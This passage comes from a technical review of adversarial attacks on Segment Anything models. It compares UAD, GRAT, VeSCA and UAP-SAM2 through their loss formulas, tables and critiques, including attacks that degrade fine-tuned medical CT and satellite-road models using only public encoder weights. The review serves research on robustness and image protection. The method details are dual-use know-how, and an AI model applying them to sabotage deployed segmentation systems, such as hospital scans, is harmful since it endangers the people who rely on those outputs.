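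FastSAM's low scores are even harder to interpret. The weakest attack left it at 38.13%, less than ten points above its score under UAD, and much of the shortfall may have existed before any attack. Lu and colleagues suggest that limited training data made the model less robust.

All the attacks look weak on SAM-B, given that the attacker has that model's weights. In the original Attack-SAM experiments, noise computed from 400 clicks left an mIoU of about 10% on unseen clicks, while Lu and colleagues' version of the attack left 68.07% at the same budget. Their test includes boxes and very many masks per image, and it compares predictions with annotations instead of SAM's clean masks. Those differences could make the attack harder, but the gap is so large that their baseline may also have been weaker than the original Attack-SAM. The table is therefore poor evidence for their broader claim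 that feature attacks beat mask-targeted ones.

### Changing the optimiser and the source model

Lu and colleagues report that UAD also beat the other methods at a budget of 4/255. They illustrate the effects of the individual losses mostly with pictures of the deformed targets. The layout hardly changed without the deformation loss, and the pieces lost their natural shapes without the control loss. More trial steps brought the final embedding closer to the target, but going from four steps to 40 added little. These tests don't measure how many points of mIoU each loss contributes.

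Momentum weakened UAD on all three SAM models, as it had weakened PATA, though it helped slightly on FastSAM. Randomly resizing the image during optimisation, another standard way to improve transfer, weakened UAD on all four models. Evidently, techniques designed for classifiers do not always help here.

The choice of source model mattered more. The table again gives mIoU in per cent.

| Noise computed on | SAM-B | SAM-L | SAM-H | FastSAM |
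|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-B | 51.53 | 66.07 | 68.96 | 28.83 |
| SAM-L | 61.67 | 55.41 | 68.98 | 31.27 |
| SAM-H | 61.06 | 63.92 | 63.31 | 30.60 |
| SAM-B and SAM-L together | 50.54 | 59.67 | 68.35 | 27.36 |

Noise from a larger source model did not reliably transfer better. On SAM-H, noise from SAM-L did no more damage than noise from the much smaller SAM-B. Combining the two sources helped most on SAM-L, but SAM-L was itself one of the sources. On SAM-H, which was not a source, the combination gained only 0.6 points over SAM-B alone.

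Even with full access to SAM-H, UAD left it at 63.31%, while Croce and Hein's untargeted attack left it at 7.33% with the same budget. The two attacks can't be ranked from these results because the tests used different images, prompts and numbers of steps. But the gap makes it unlikely that having a target is what matters when the attacker has the model's weights.

### Is the image manifold the right explanation?

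The best support for Lu and colleagues' account is an example in which the target's content carries over to a second model. They attacked a photograph of a marble sculpture and gave FastSAM the prompt "Marble". FastSAM marked an area that was background in the original but contained part of the statue in the deformed target, so the false layout had apparently transferred. This is one example, with a larger budget of 12/255.

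The result for SEEM is harder to explain this way. UAD did not transfer to it, although the targets were just as close to natural images as before. Lu and colleagues attribute this to SEEM's training on labelled scenes, which makes its features encode a lot of information about object classes. That may be right, but it would mean that a natural-looking target helps only between models with similar feature spaces. Croce and Hein's untargeted noise also transferred poorly from SAM to SEEM.

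In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) attribute weak transfer to the way fine-tuning changes a model's gradients, and do not mention natural images. Because of this change, the direction that moves the public SAM's embedding furthest differs from the best direction for the fine-tuned model. They therefore make the attack less sensitive to errors in the gradient. If that is enough, an untargeted attack can transfer without a target picture.

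Results on SAM 3 also count against a general rule. The attack by Wang and colleagues relies heavily on an untargeted push, and its noise transfers to SAM 3.1 without further optimisation. However, the two models are closely related and the attack also aims at the masks and their scores, so the transfer may not come from the push alone.

A cleaner experiment would keep the loss, optimiser and number of steps the same and change only the target. One attack could pull towards a photograph, another towards an image of random static, and a third towards a random embedding at the same distance. If the noise transferred well only when the target was the photograph, the manifold account would be much stronger. There is fair evidence that the targeted attacks Lu and colleagues tested transfer better between versions of SAM, but little evidence about why.

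### A "right to be unsegmented"

Lu and colleagues present UAD as a form of protection that would give every picture "the right to be unsegmented". With a promptable model, anyone can cut a person or an artwork out of a picture with one click and use it in an advertisement or a misleading news image. To prevent this, owners would add the noise before uploading their pictures, as in Croce and Hein's proposal.

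This reverses the usual roles: the owner runs the attack, and the person using the segmentation model is the adversary. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, points out that it also reverses what counts as a demanding test. A white-box attack is the worst case for someone defending a model, but success on a known model means little to an owner, whose protection has to work on a model they can rarely inspect. By that standard, UAD's result on SAM-H, where more than three quarters of the masks kept an IoU of at least 50%, matters more than its result on SAM-B.

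Average scores also overstate the protection. A thief needs only one good mask, so the protection works only if every prompt for an object fails. Suppose each prompt fails with probability 0.234, the share of masks that fell below 50% on SAM-H. If failures were independent, three attempts would all fail about 1.3% of the time. But all the prompts use the same damaged embedding, so their failures are linked and the true figure probably lies between 1.3% and 23.4%. A thief can also repair a rough outline by hand.

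The owner has to choose the noise before publication and cannot change it in copies that others have already downloaded. The adversary can respond at leisure. The survey finds that researchers have tested most protective methods only against adversaries who respond weakly or not at all. Lu and colleagues' main tests likewise pass the attacked pictures straight to the models. Several responses could defeat the protection:

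- Compression, resizing or a program that removes adversarial noise could weaken the pattern. The thief could also crop the picture around the wanted object, since Croce and Hein found that separate crops sometimes restored masks.
- The thief could switch to a model with different features, such as SEEM, or wait for a newer one. Even when Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vanish into Thin Air*, recomputed UAD on SAM 2 as a universal pattern, mIoU on video remained at 49% to 54%, compared with a clean average above 76%.
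- Someone could harden the encoder. Long and colleagues improved SAM's resistance to several attacks by adapting only a small part of its parameters, and a thief could use such a model too.

Lu and colleagues consider an alternative in which publishers of segmentation models agree not to process protected pictures. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce and would not cover copies of the models that people already have.

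### A blank canvas for detecting forgery

Protective noise is more reliable when the owner or an investigator chooses the model. *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* (Song, Luo and Wan, 2025) uses it to reveal later edits to a picture. The added noise stops SAM from distinguishing separate objects, as if the picture were a blank canvas. If someone then replaces part of the picture, the noise in that part disappears, and SAM responds to the new content. An investigator runs SAM on the suspect picture and looks for the area that stands out. The noise only has to work on the investigator's copy of SAM, so it doesn't need to transfer to unknown models.

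Unsegment Anything pushes SAM's mask scores, rather than its embedding, towards one constant at all positions, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 on the ViT-H version. Song and colleagues set the constant to 15 and call this a typical background score, although SAM treats positive scores as part of an object. The sign may not matter much for detecting edits, as long as the untouched parts of the picture look uniform. SAM could still detect edges and textures after a plain attack, so the method concentrates the noise in fine detail.

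On pictures edited with five AI tools, the method found the altered pixels with F1 scores of 0.954 to 0.973. EditGuard, which hides information in the picture for later comparison, was about as accurate, with scores of 0.965 to 0.968. In a separate test of the components, the full method had an F1 of 0.964, which fell to 0.945 when the pictures were randomly degraded. Without any noise, F1 was 0.352, but the paper pairs that figure with an IoU of 0.378. At least one of those two numbers must be wrong, because F1 on pixels is the same measure as Dice, which is never lower than IoU.

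The noise must survive ordinary handling of the picture but disappear wherever someone makes an edit. A forger who regenerates the whole picture with an AI model could remove the noise everywhere, so the edited area would no longer stand out. A forger who knows the method could instead make the edit, then run the same optimisation on the result to give the forged picture a new blank canvas. SAM's weights are public, so the forger would need nothing from the owner to do this. Song and colleagues' main experiments do not test either approach.

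## GRAT and VeSCA: attacking models fine-tuned from SAM through its public encoder

An attacker often has no control over the model, unlike an investigator who uses Song and colleagues' forgery detector. A company that wants to outline organs in CT scans or trace roads in satellite photographs may fine-tune SAM, which means training its public weights further on the company's own labelled images, and then keep the new weights private. An attacker can download the original SAM but has no access to the company's model, its training data or even a description of its task.

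Xia and colleagues found that an attacker with access only to the original SAM can fool models fine-tuned from it. Their attack cut the average Dice score of a fine-tuned CT model from 81.88% to 5.22%. The attacker does need to get hold of the image and alter it before the fine-tuned model processes it. Someone who uploads images to an online service can do this, but someone who wants to disrupt a hospital's scans would first have to break into its systems.

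### What the public and private models share

According to Xia and colleagues, developers usually fine-tune SAM's image encoder and train a new prompt encoder and mask decoder from scratch. A mask-targeted attack on the public SAM therefore targets a decoder that the fine-tuned model does not use. The encoder often changes much less. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. Developers can also add small trainable modules, called adapters, to the frozen encoder. *SAM Fails to Segment Anything?* (2023) used adapters to adapt SAM to shadows and camouflaged objects.

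Write φ_τ for the fine-tuned encoder, J_τ for its Jacobian and J for the Jacobian of the public encoder. For small noise δ,

φ_τ(x + δ) − φ_τ(x) ≈ J_τδ = Jδ + (J_τ − J)δ

The attacker can make Jδ large using only public weights. The remaining term is unknown, but it is unlikely to cancel Jδ if fine-tuning changed the encoder only slightly. The private decoder then receives displaced features, regardless of its task.

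Small changes to the layers can compound, however, because a deep encoder's Jacobian is the product of its layers' Jacobians. If fine-tuning changed each of 12 layers' Jacobians by 5%, the product could change by up to 1.05¹² − 1, or about 80%. Xia and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of ordinary embedding attacks to this accumulated error.

### GRAT's starting pattern and noisy loss

Xia and colleagues' attack, UMI-GRAT (GRAT for short), combines a universal starting pattern with a loss that allows for errors in the gradient.

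The attacker computes the starting pattern once, in advance, on the public ViT-H encoder. Xia and colleagues used 10,000 images from SA-1B and 10,000 from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The pattern should disturb the features of most images by itself, and it should also be a good place to start a short attack on a new image. Each round therefore begins with two copies of the current pattern, δ₁ and δ₂. The algorithm improves δ₁ with runs of five ordinary gradient steps. It gives δ₂ the smallest changes that push the feature loss past a threshold. The pattern then moves towards both results:

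δ ← δ + η · ½[(δ₁ − δ) + (δ₂ − δ)]

Xia and colleagues ran seven rounds with η = 1, which makes the new pattern the average of the two copies. The update comes from Reptile, a method for finding starting points from which a few training steps produce a large improvement.

For each image it attacks, GRAT adds one FGSM step of 4/255 to the pattern to bring the image's average features closer to those of natural photographs. The published pseudocode has a sign that would move them further away, which may be a misprint.

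Ten steps of 2/255 follow, within a budget of 10/255. Let dᵢ be the difference between the attacked and clean features after the i-th of the encoder's m modules. An ordinary embedding attack maximises the size of d_m alone. GRAT maximises

‖d_m + (1/(m−1)) Σᵢ ξᵢdᵢ‖, with i running from 1 to m − 1

where the ξᵢ are random Gaussian numbers. They imitate the unknown changes that fine-tuning makes to each layer, so that the attack depends less on the exact gradient of the public encoder.

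If the random numbers are independent and average zero, the expected square of the ℓ2 version of the formula is ‖d_m‖² plus a small multiple of the sum of all the earlier ‖dᵢ‖². GRAT therefore also rewards noise that moves features early in the encoder. This may partly explain why the attack transfers, because early features depend on fewer altered layers and should respond more similarly in the two models.

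### Organs, shadows and camouflage

The CT model used a ViT-B encoder with LoRA and segmented 13 types of organ. The shadow and camouflage models used ViT-H with adapters. All of them had new decoders. In the table, "plain embedding attack" means repeated FGSM with momentum, and BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image during optimisation. ILPD is the refinement of TAP that Lu and colleagues also tested.

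| Attack | CT organs, Dice (lower is stronger) | Shadows, balanced error (higher is stronger) | Camouflage, mean absolute error (higher is stronger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.025 |
| Plain embedding attack | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.214 |
| BSR | 25.7 | 5.20 | 0.146 |
| ILPD | 33.65 | 4.40 | 0.245 |
| GRAT's starting pattern only | 37.54 | 4.72 | 0.247 |
| GRAT's loss only | 6.34 | 8.07 | 0.218 |
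| Full GRAT | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.248 |

The plain attack halved the CT score, so an attacker can do serious damage with the public encoder alone. GRAT's loss accounts for nearly all the further damage. Across five runs with different random seeds on a subset of the scans, the Dice score under GRAT had a standard deviation of only 0.28 points, so random variation does not explain the gap between the two attacks.

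GRAT raised the shadow model's balanced error from 1.43 to 12.46, but the model still classified most pixels correctly. Balanced error is the average of the percentage error rates on shadow pixels and on all other pixels, so a model that found no shadows would score 50. Even if every error under GRAT were a missed shadow, the model would have missed only about a quarter of the shadow area.

On COD10K, the camouflage dataset in the table, GRAT's loss made almost no difference, and the gain came from the starting pattern. Xia and colleagues note that these pictures resemble SAM's own training images. The two encoders probably respond to them similarly, leaving little gradient error to correct. ILPD did about as well as GRAT on COD10K and was slightly stronger on CAMO, another camouflage dataset.

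Once the starting pattern exists, GRAT takes 0.36 seconds per image on ViT-B, compared with 0.32 for the plain attack. Xia and colleagues also present it as an addition to other attacks, but only some combinations helped. Adding ILPD strengthened the attack, lowering the CT score further to 3.52%, whereas adding BSR weakened it, reducing the shadow error from 12.46 to 7.00. An attacker may also have to guess which size of SAM the company started from, and how well GRAT transferred between the public encoders depended heavily on the source model. All the tests used the first SAM and models built on it, not SAM 3.

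### VeSCA searches for a region

GRAT produces one attacked image per picture. If that image lies near the edge of the set that misleads the public encoder, a small change to the encoder could make the image harmless. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Vertex-Refining Simplicial Complex Attack (VeSCA), which looks for a whole region of harmful images in the hope that it overlaps with the region that misleads the fine-tuned model.

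A simplex is the simplest shape with a given number of corners, or vertices, such as a line segment, a triangle or a tetrahedron. A simplicial complex is a collection of these shapes. In VeSCA, each vertex is an attacked copy of the image, and each point inside the shape is a weighted average of the copies. If the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, each pixel's value is 0.4 times its value in the first copy, plus 0.3 times its value in the second, and so on. If every copy is within 10/255 of the original, every weighted average is too.

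VeSCA builds four tetrahedra:

1. It finds one attacked image with ten momentum steps. If φ̄ is the average embedding of 40 random SA-1B images, the objective is to maximise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₁ − ‖φ(x + δ) − φ̄‖₁. The noise moves the embedding away from the original and towards that of a typical SAM training image.
2. This image is the first vertex of one tetrahedron. To get a starting vertex for each of the other three, VeSCA cuts the image into a 64×64 grid of patches, rotates them at random and rearranges them.
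3. It adds the remaining vertices one at a time. Each new vertex starts at the average of the existing ones, which stay fixed, and moves for ten steps. At every step, VeSCA samples random points from the growing shape and moves the new vertex so that their embeddings end up further from the original. From the third vertex on, a bonus for volume also pushes the vertices apart.
4. It draws random weights, with every combination equally likely, and uses the resulting point as the attacked image.

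Averaging favours changes that the vertices share. If four vertices change a pixel by +10, +10, +10 and −10, an equal mix changes it by only +5, but if all four change it by +10, so does the mix. The volume bonus works against this by rewarding differences between the vertices, so it needs a moderate weight. In the supplement, Qin and colleagues report the best results at a weight of 0.1.

VeSCA's published pseudocode has no step that brings the vertices back within the perturbation budget, although the stated objective requires one. Rotating and rearranging patches can change pixels by far more than the 10/255 allowed, so the comparison with GRAT at equal budgets is fair only if the actual code includes that step.

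Qin and colleagues call the pull towards φ̄ "domain re-adaptation". It makes the features of unfamiliar images, such as satellite photographs, more like those of the images SAM was trained on. They argue that without it, the public encoder's gradients point in different directions from the private model's. The method uses 40 reference images instead of GRAT's 20,000-image starting pattern, and increasing the number to as many as 200 made little difference.

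On the shadow model, VeSCA had a balanced error of 6.26 without the pull and 13.23 with it. GRAT reached 11.96 in the same study, so VeSCA's search for a region beat GRAT only when combined with the pull.

### What the 12.7% measures

The abstract reports that VeSCA improved performance by 12.7% over earlier methods, across three categories of model and five datasets. The models are grouped by how they adapt SAM's encoder, if at all. Grounded SAM, which combines SAM with an object detector, keeps the original encoder. The shadow and camouflage models add adapters to it. SAM-Road, which extracts road maps from satellite images, fine-tunes all of the encoder's weights.

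The structure score below measures how well the predicted mask preserves an object's shape. The last column shows the relative change from the best earlier attack, which was not always GRAT.

| Dataset and measure | No attack | Attack-SAM | GRAT | VeSCA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISTD shadows, balanced error (higher is stronger) | 1.011 | 1.433 | 11.960 | 13.228 | 10.60% |
| CAMO, structure score (lower is stronger) | 0.847 | 0.658 | 0.335 | 0.316 | 4.53% |
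| CAMO, mean absolute error (higher is stronger) | 0.070 | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.320 | 2.56% |
| CHAMELEON, structure score (lower is stronger) | 0.896 | 0.615 | 0.322 | 0.317 | 1.55% |
| CHAMELEON, mean absolute error (higher is stronger) | 0.033 | 0.117 | 0.326 | 0.330 | 1.23% |
| CityScale roads, recall (lower is stronger) | 67.913 | 47.147 | 22.964 | 20.045 | 12.71% |
| SegInW objects, average precision (lower is stronger) | 51.256 | 46.391 | 32.839 | 28.934 | 10.32% |

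The headline figure of 12.7% is the largest of the seven gains, which average 6.2%. It comes from SAM-Road's recall, the share of the true road network that the model finds, and is calculated as (22.964 − 20.045)/22.964. The two attacks differ by 2.9 percentage points, and each lowered recall by about 45 points or more.

The differences on CHAMELEON are too small to mean much. The dataset has only 76 images, and when Xia and colleagues repeated runs on a subset of it, GRAT's scores varied by about as much as the gap between GRAT and VeSCA.

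VeSCA also does far more computation than GRAT, so some of its gain may come from a longer search. Qin and colleagues found that six samples per step worked best. With four tetrahedra, three added vertices each and ten steps per vertex, that makes 720 gradient computations on top of the initial ten, while GRAT needs 11 per picture. They suggest spreading the tetrahedra over several processors, which reduces the running time but not the total computation. They also studied VeSCA's settings on the shadow dataset, which an attacker without the private model couldn't do.

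Attack-SAM was the weakest attack on all seven measures, clearly behind even the plain embedding attack. Qin and colleagues attribute this to its noise overfitting to the complete public SAM. Computing the noise from more clicks might have narrowed the gap, but the attacker still wouldn't know the decoder that the company trained itself. Attacking features has a much clearer advantage on these fine-tuned models than on the original SAM, where the attacker knows the decoder.

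### From displaced features to failed tasks

Xia and colleagues measured how far their noise moved the embedding in the public and private encoders. The plain attack moved it much less in the private CT and shadow encoders than in the public one, while GRAT moved it only slightly less. On camouflage images, both attacks moved the embedding nearly as far in the private encoder as in the public one. GRAT's advantage in task scores is correspondingly large for CT and shadow images and small for camouflage images.

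This comparison across three tasks does not show that the pictures with the most displaced features fail worst. The decoder also matters. As with the public SAM, a large displacement makes failure possible but does not guarantee it. GRAT's displacement transferred well to both the CT and shadow encoders, yet the CT model collapsed while the shadow model still labeled most pixels correctly. This is probably because telling 13 organs apart requires more from the features than telling shadow from light.

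Qin and colleagues plot a different distance, between the public and private encoders' features for the same attacked image. A low value means that the two encoders produce similar features. Noise that moved neither embedding could also give a low value, so this distance is little evidence of damage unless we also know how far the attack moved the embeddings.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence from image classifiers in *Downstream Transfer Attack*. They attacked various layers of three public encoders, measured the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features, and tested the same noise on versions of the encoders fine-tuned to classify CIFAR-10 images. The lower the similarity in the public encoder, the more often the fine-tuned model failed, whichever layer they attacked. An attacker can therefore estimate the chance of success without seeing the private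 model.

The best layer to attack depended on how the public encoder was trained. For encoders trained with MAE, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images, the best layer was one of the first three. Meta started SAM's encoder from MAE weights, which would fit the idea that GRAT benefits from shifting early features. The attack also worked on a segmentation model built on an MAE encoder, lowering mIoU on ADE20K from 48.13% to 15.54%.

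### How far fine-tuning moves the encoder

Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, analyse classifiers that different users train separately from a shared starting point. If w_A and w_V are the attacker's and victim's weights and x′ is an attacked image with correct answer y, then

|L(w_A, x′, y) − L(w_V, x′, y)| ≤ ι · ‖w_A − w_V‖

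where ι limits how fast the loss can change with the weights. An image that causes a high loss on one model must also cause a high loss on a sufficiently similar one. As the weights move apart, this guarantee weakens, but the attack may still succeed.

Results on classifiers differ on how much protection the extra distance gives. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, noise that displaced the features of the public encoder DINOv2 reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on it to 0.2%. Accuracy under attack was 10.4% after fine-tuning with LoRA and 92.4% after fine-tuning all the weights. Two other encoders showed the same pattern. Zheng, Ma and colleagues found almost no protection. Averaged over ten datasets and three encoders, their attack made models misclassify 95.22% of images after LoRA and 93.11% after full fine-tuning.

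The strength of the noise may explain part of the disagreement. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* fixed the noise level at 40 decibels, a typical change of about 2.5/255 per pixel value. Zheng, Ma and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10/255 and chose the most vulnerable layers for each image. The training recipe also matters, because the term "full fine-tuning" specifies which weights can change but not by how much. The average from Zheng, Ma and colleagues also hides large differences. For an encoder trained with the DINO method and fine-tuned to read house numbers, the error rate under attack was 78% with LoRA but 37% with full fine-tuning.

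Full fine-tuning may protect a model better against attacks built on substitutes, meaning other models fine-tuned from the same encoder, than against attacks built on the public encoder. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers from 21 public encoders and attacked each with noise made on its substitutes. This noise was much less effective when all of the victim's weights had been retrained. Noise that displaced the features of the shared public encoder remained effective and usually beat noise from the substitutes. Each substitute has moved away from the public weights in its own direction, so it can be further from the victim than the public weights are.

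For SAM itself, the evidence on full fine-tuning comes mainly from SAM-Road. *Segment Anything Model for Road Network Graph Extraction* (2024) trained its whole ViT-B encoder, but at a tenth of the base learning rate, which probably kept the encoder close to the original. VeSCA removed 70% of SAM-Road's recall and 44% of the average precision of Grounded SAM, which uses SAM's encoder unchanged. These drops are hard to compare because the two scores measure different things and Grounded SAM also relies on a separate detector that the noise did not target. Using the same noise to attack copies of one model saved at intervals during fine-tuning would show much more clearly how quickly the shared weakness fades.

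## SAM 2: corrupting features across video frames

SAM 2 extends SAM to video. It tracks objects across frames, predicting each mask from the current frame and stored features from earlier ones. This gives an attacker more features to corrupt, but intact features from other frames can also help the model recover.

### How SAM 2 uses earlier frames

The first SAM would need a new prompt in every frame of a video. *SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that needs a prompt in only one frame, typically the first. Users can add prompts in later frames if the mask becomes inaccurate.

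The image encoder, a vision transformer called Hiera, embeds each frame separately. After the decoder draws a mask, a small memory encoder shrinks the mask, adds it to the frame's embedding and processes the sum into the frame's memory, a grid with 64 numbers at each position. SAM 2 always keeps the memory of the prompted frame, along with those of the six most recent frames. *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2* (2024) explains that SAM 2 drops the oldest of these six whenever a new one arrives.

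Before the decoder draws the next mask, four layers of memory attention mix the stored memories into the current embedding. Write mₜ for the memory of frame t, Mₜ for its mask, A for memory attention and E for the memory encoder. If the user prompts only frame 1, a later frame works like this:

Mₜ = g(A(φ(xₜ), m₁, mₜ₋₆, …, mₜ₋₁))

mₜ = E(φ(xₜ), Mₜ)

The memory bank also holds object pointers, short vectors that the decoder produces with each mask to summarise what the object is. The decoder also estimates whether the object is visible, so SAM 2 can return an empty mask when something hides it.

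If an attacker corrupts only frame 50, its memory directly affects frames 51 to 56 and then leaves the memory bank, although the errors it caused in those frames can carry over to later ones. A corrupted first frame directly affects every later mask. When SAM 2 segments a single image, the memory bank is empty and the model works much like the original SAM.

### Why older attacks do less damage

In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou and colleagues tested attacks designed for SAM on SAM 2, with a budget of 10/255. DarkSAM, the universal attack that inverts masks and distorts fine texture, cut SAM's average score on the video datasets YouTube-VOS and MOSE by 98.25% of its original value, but cut SAM 2's by only 22.26%.

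Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to guidance from the stored prompt and the memory of earlier frames, but their single-frame results are a reason to doubt this. When they computed DarkSAM's noise on SAM2-T, the smallest version of SAM 2, mIoU on YouTube-VOS was 67.51% for videos and 64.38% for single frames. On MOSE, SAM2-T did better on single frames, with 64.38% compared with 51.96% on video. If memory were the main protection, the attack should have been much stronger on single frames, where there is no memory. SAM 2's new encoder and broader training data, which Zhou and colleagues also mention, probably explain much of its resistance.

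### Two diagnostic tests

In the first test, Zhou and colleagues used DarkSAM to compute noise on the prompted first frame of YouTube-VOS videos, then added it to that frame and all later ones. They raised the noise budget from 10/255 to 32/255, but even at the highest level SAM 2 still followed the objects fairly well in the examples shown. The test therefore shows that noise computed on one frame generalises poorly to the rest of the video. Although they describe it as a one-shot attack on the first frame, it doesn't show what happens when only that frame is corrupted.

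In the other test, Zhou and colleagues attacked one randomly chosen middle frame. SAM 2 still segmented that frame well when the features in its memory were intact, but the mask became noticeably worse when they also disturbed the features stored from earlier frames. This fits the design of memory attention, which can use seven other frames to segment a damaged one. The evidence is again only example pictures, without scores.

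Zhou and colleagues then added one universal pattern to consecutive frames and measured how similar each frame's features were to those of the previous frame and the first frame. Both similarities fell as the video went on, which they call an avalanche effect. If they measured the encoder's output, noise in earlier frames can't have caused the decline, because the encoder processes each frame separately. Similarity to the first frame also tends to fall in a clean video as objects and the camera move. Errors that build up from frame to frame could appear only after memory attention, in the conditioned features or the masks.

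### The three losses of UAP-SAM2

Zhou and colleagues based their attack, UAP-SAM2, on these tests. It computes one perturbation δ for all videos and frames. Its objective is the sum of a mask-targeted loss and two feature-targeted losses. Let x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + δ be the attacked version of frame i.

**Semantic confusion** tries to make SAM 2 mistake the object for background. With s for the map of mask scores, m₊ for the object's area and m₋ for the background, the loss for each frame is

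BCE(s · m₊, y₋) + BCE((1 − s) · m₋, y₋)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, and y₋ is −1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Targets for this loss normally lie between 0 and 1. With a target of −1, the loss keeps falling as the raw score falls, so there is no limit on how far the attack tries to lower a position's score, whereas Attack-SAM stops at −10. As printed, the other term raises the scores of background positions, which would make SAM 2 mark background as part of the object, but the accompanying text describes keeping those positions classified as background.

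**Feature shift** moves each frame's embedding away from its clean value and towards the embeddings of frames from other videos. Zhou and colleagues first average the embeddings of several randomly altered copies of the clean frame to get a reference eᵢ. The attack then minimises

cos(φ(x̃ᵢ), eᵢ)/τ − log Σₖ exp(cos(φ(x̃ᵢ), φ(xₖ))/τ)

where the xₖ are frames from other videos and τ controls how strongly the loss favours the closest ones. Like the attack by Lu and colleagues, this gives the embedding somewhere to go as well as something to leave. Averaging over altered copies should also stop the noise from exploiting accidental details of one frame.

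**Memory misalignment** makes consecutive attacked frames look different to the encoder by minimising

cos(φ(x̃ᵢ₊₁), φ(x̃ᵢ))

The feature shift and memory misalignment terms here have the opposite signs to those in the published formulas. Minimising the published total would make the features more similar, so the signs here follow the stated aims.

Despite its name, memory misalignment uses neither the memory encoder nor the memory bank. It relies on the fact that each memory contains the frame's embedding. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, targets the memory itself. That attack, called AdvPCS, runs the tracker on clean and attacked video and compares how the memories and object pointers change from one frame to the next:

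cos(Δoᵃᵢ, Δoᶜᵢ) + cos(Δmᵃᵢ, Δmᶜᵢ)

Here o is the object pointer, m the memory feature and Δ the change since the previous frame, and a and c mean attacked and clean. Minimising the sum makes the stored information change differently from how it would in the clean video. Two attacked frames can differ just because the scene changes, so the clean video is a more useful reference.

Only semantic confusion depends on a prompt. UAP-SAM2 divides each frame into equal regions and places one random prompt in each to keep semantic confusion from overfitting. It worked best with 256 regions, among tested settings that ranged from 8 to 512.

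### How much damage UAP-SAM2 does

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 videos, using 15 consecutive frames from each, and separately on 500 single frames. The table shows mIoU in per cent, averaged over SAM2-T, SAM2-S and SAM2.1-T, all small versions of the model, with a noise budget of 10/255. The test prompt was always a click, and the column headings give the type of prompt used to compute the noise.

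| Dataset | Video, noise from clicks | Video, noise from boxes | Single frames, noise from clicks | Single frames, noise from boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VOS | 38.6 | 38.2 | 25.9 | 40.5 |
| DAVIS | 45.1 | 45.3 | 47.4 | 42.6 |
| MOSE | 41.1 | 44.4 | 50.5 | 51.3 |

Without an attack, SAM 2 averaged more than 76% across the videos and single frames. The reported drops imply a clean score of about 90.9% on DAVIS videos, so the attack cut that score roughly in half. On video, switching from box to click prompts made little difference. A budget of 4/255 still lowered mIoU by about 33 points on average.

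Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attack is consistently stronger on video than on single frames, and they attribute this to its effect on consecutive frames. The scores under attack don't clearly support this. With noise from clicks, the average score is 41.6% on video and 41.3% on single frames, and on YouTube-VOS the single frames scored much lower than video.

They also adapted earlier attacks to produce universal noise and tested them on SAM2-T. UAPGD is a universal version of PGD, SegPGD is a version designed for segmentation, and VOSPGD comes from earlier work on attacking video segmentation. These are the results on video, again in per cent:

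| Attack | YouTube-VOS, clicks | DAVIS, clicks | MOSE, clicks | YouTube-VOS, boxes | DAVIS, boxes | MOSE, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM | 64.35 | 62.31 | 63.05 | 60.88 | 58.80 | 57.12 |
| S-RA | 61.18 | 56.20 | 60.25 | 62.45 | 57.89 | 60.82 |
| DarkSAM | 67.51 | 57.00 | 51.96 | 66.20 | 58.91 | 62.76 |
| VOSPGD | 60.91 | 54.24 | 63.47 | 63.06 | 56.20 | 65.15 |
| SegPGD | 43.24 | 52.34 | 58.89 | 63.43 | 58.54 | 65.26 |
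| UAPGD | 42.59 | 53.60 | 50.80 | 65.01 | 56.97 | 62.33 |
| UAD | 49.39 | 53.66 | 53.51 | 49.39 | 53.66 | 53.51 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 37.03 | 42.47 | 33.67 | 45.17 | 49.03 | 49.13 |

UAD, the attack by Lu and colleagues, has the same scores in both halves because it uses no prompts. When the other attacks' noise was computed with boxes and tested with clicks, UAD was the strongest of the earlier methods on all three datasets. Feature-targeted attacks should handle this kind of prompt change well, and UAP-SAM2 beat UAD by only four to five points there. With noise computed from clicks, the simple UAPGD did more damage than UAD on YouTube-VOS and MOSE and about the same on DAVIS, so attacking features had no general advantage.

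UAP-SAM2's lead over mask attacks is also smaller when the attacker computes separate noise for each sample. At 8/255, with noise computed from clicks, Attack-SAM left SAM2-T at 46% to 51% on video, compared with 42% to 47% for UAP-SAM2. With noise computed from boxes, Attack-SAM beat UAP-SAM2 on YouTube-VOS, and UAD was the strongest attack on MOSE. Much of UAP-SAM2's advantage therefore comes from finding one pattern that works on many videos.

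In the ablation on DAVIS, each version without one or more of the three losses did less damage than the complete attack on both SAM2-T and SAM2-S, which supports using the losses together. The ablation doesn't show how much of the memory misalignment loss's benefit comes from disrupting memory, because that loss also changes the current frame's features.

### Steering the tracker towards another object

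UAP-SAM2 is designed to make SAM 2 mistake an object for background. An attack could also make the tracker follow the wrong object. Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that, even without an attack, SAM 2 can confuse objects in crowded scenes, for example when there are several identical juggling balls.

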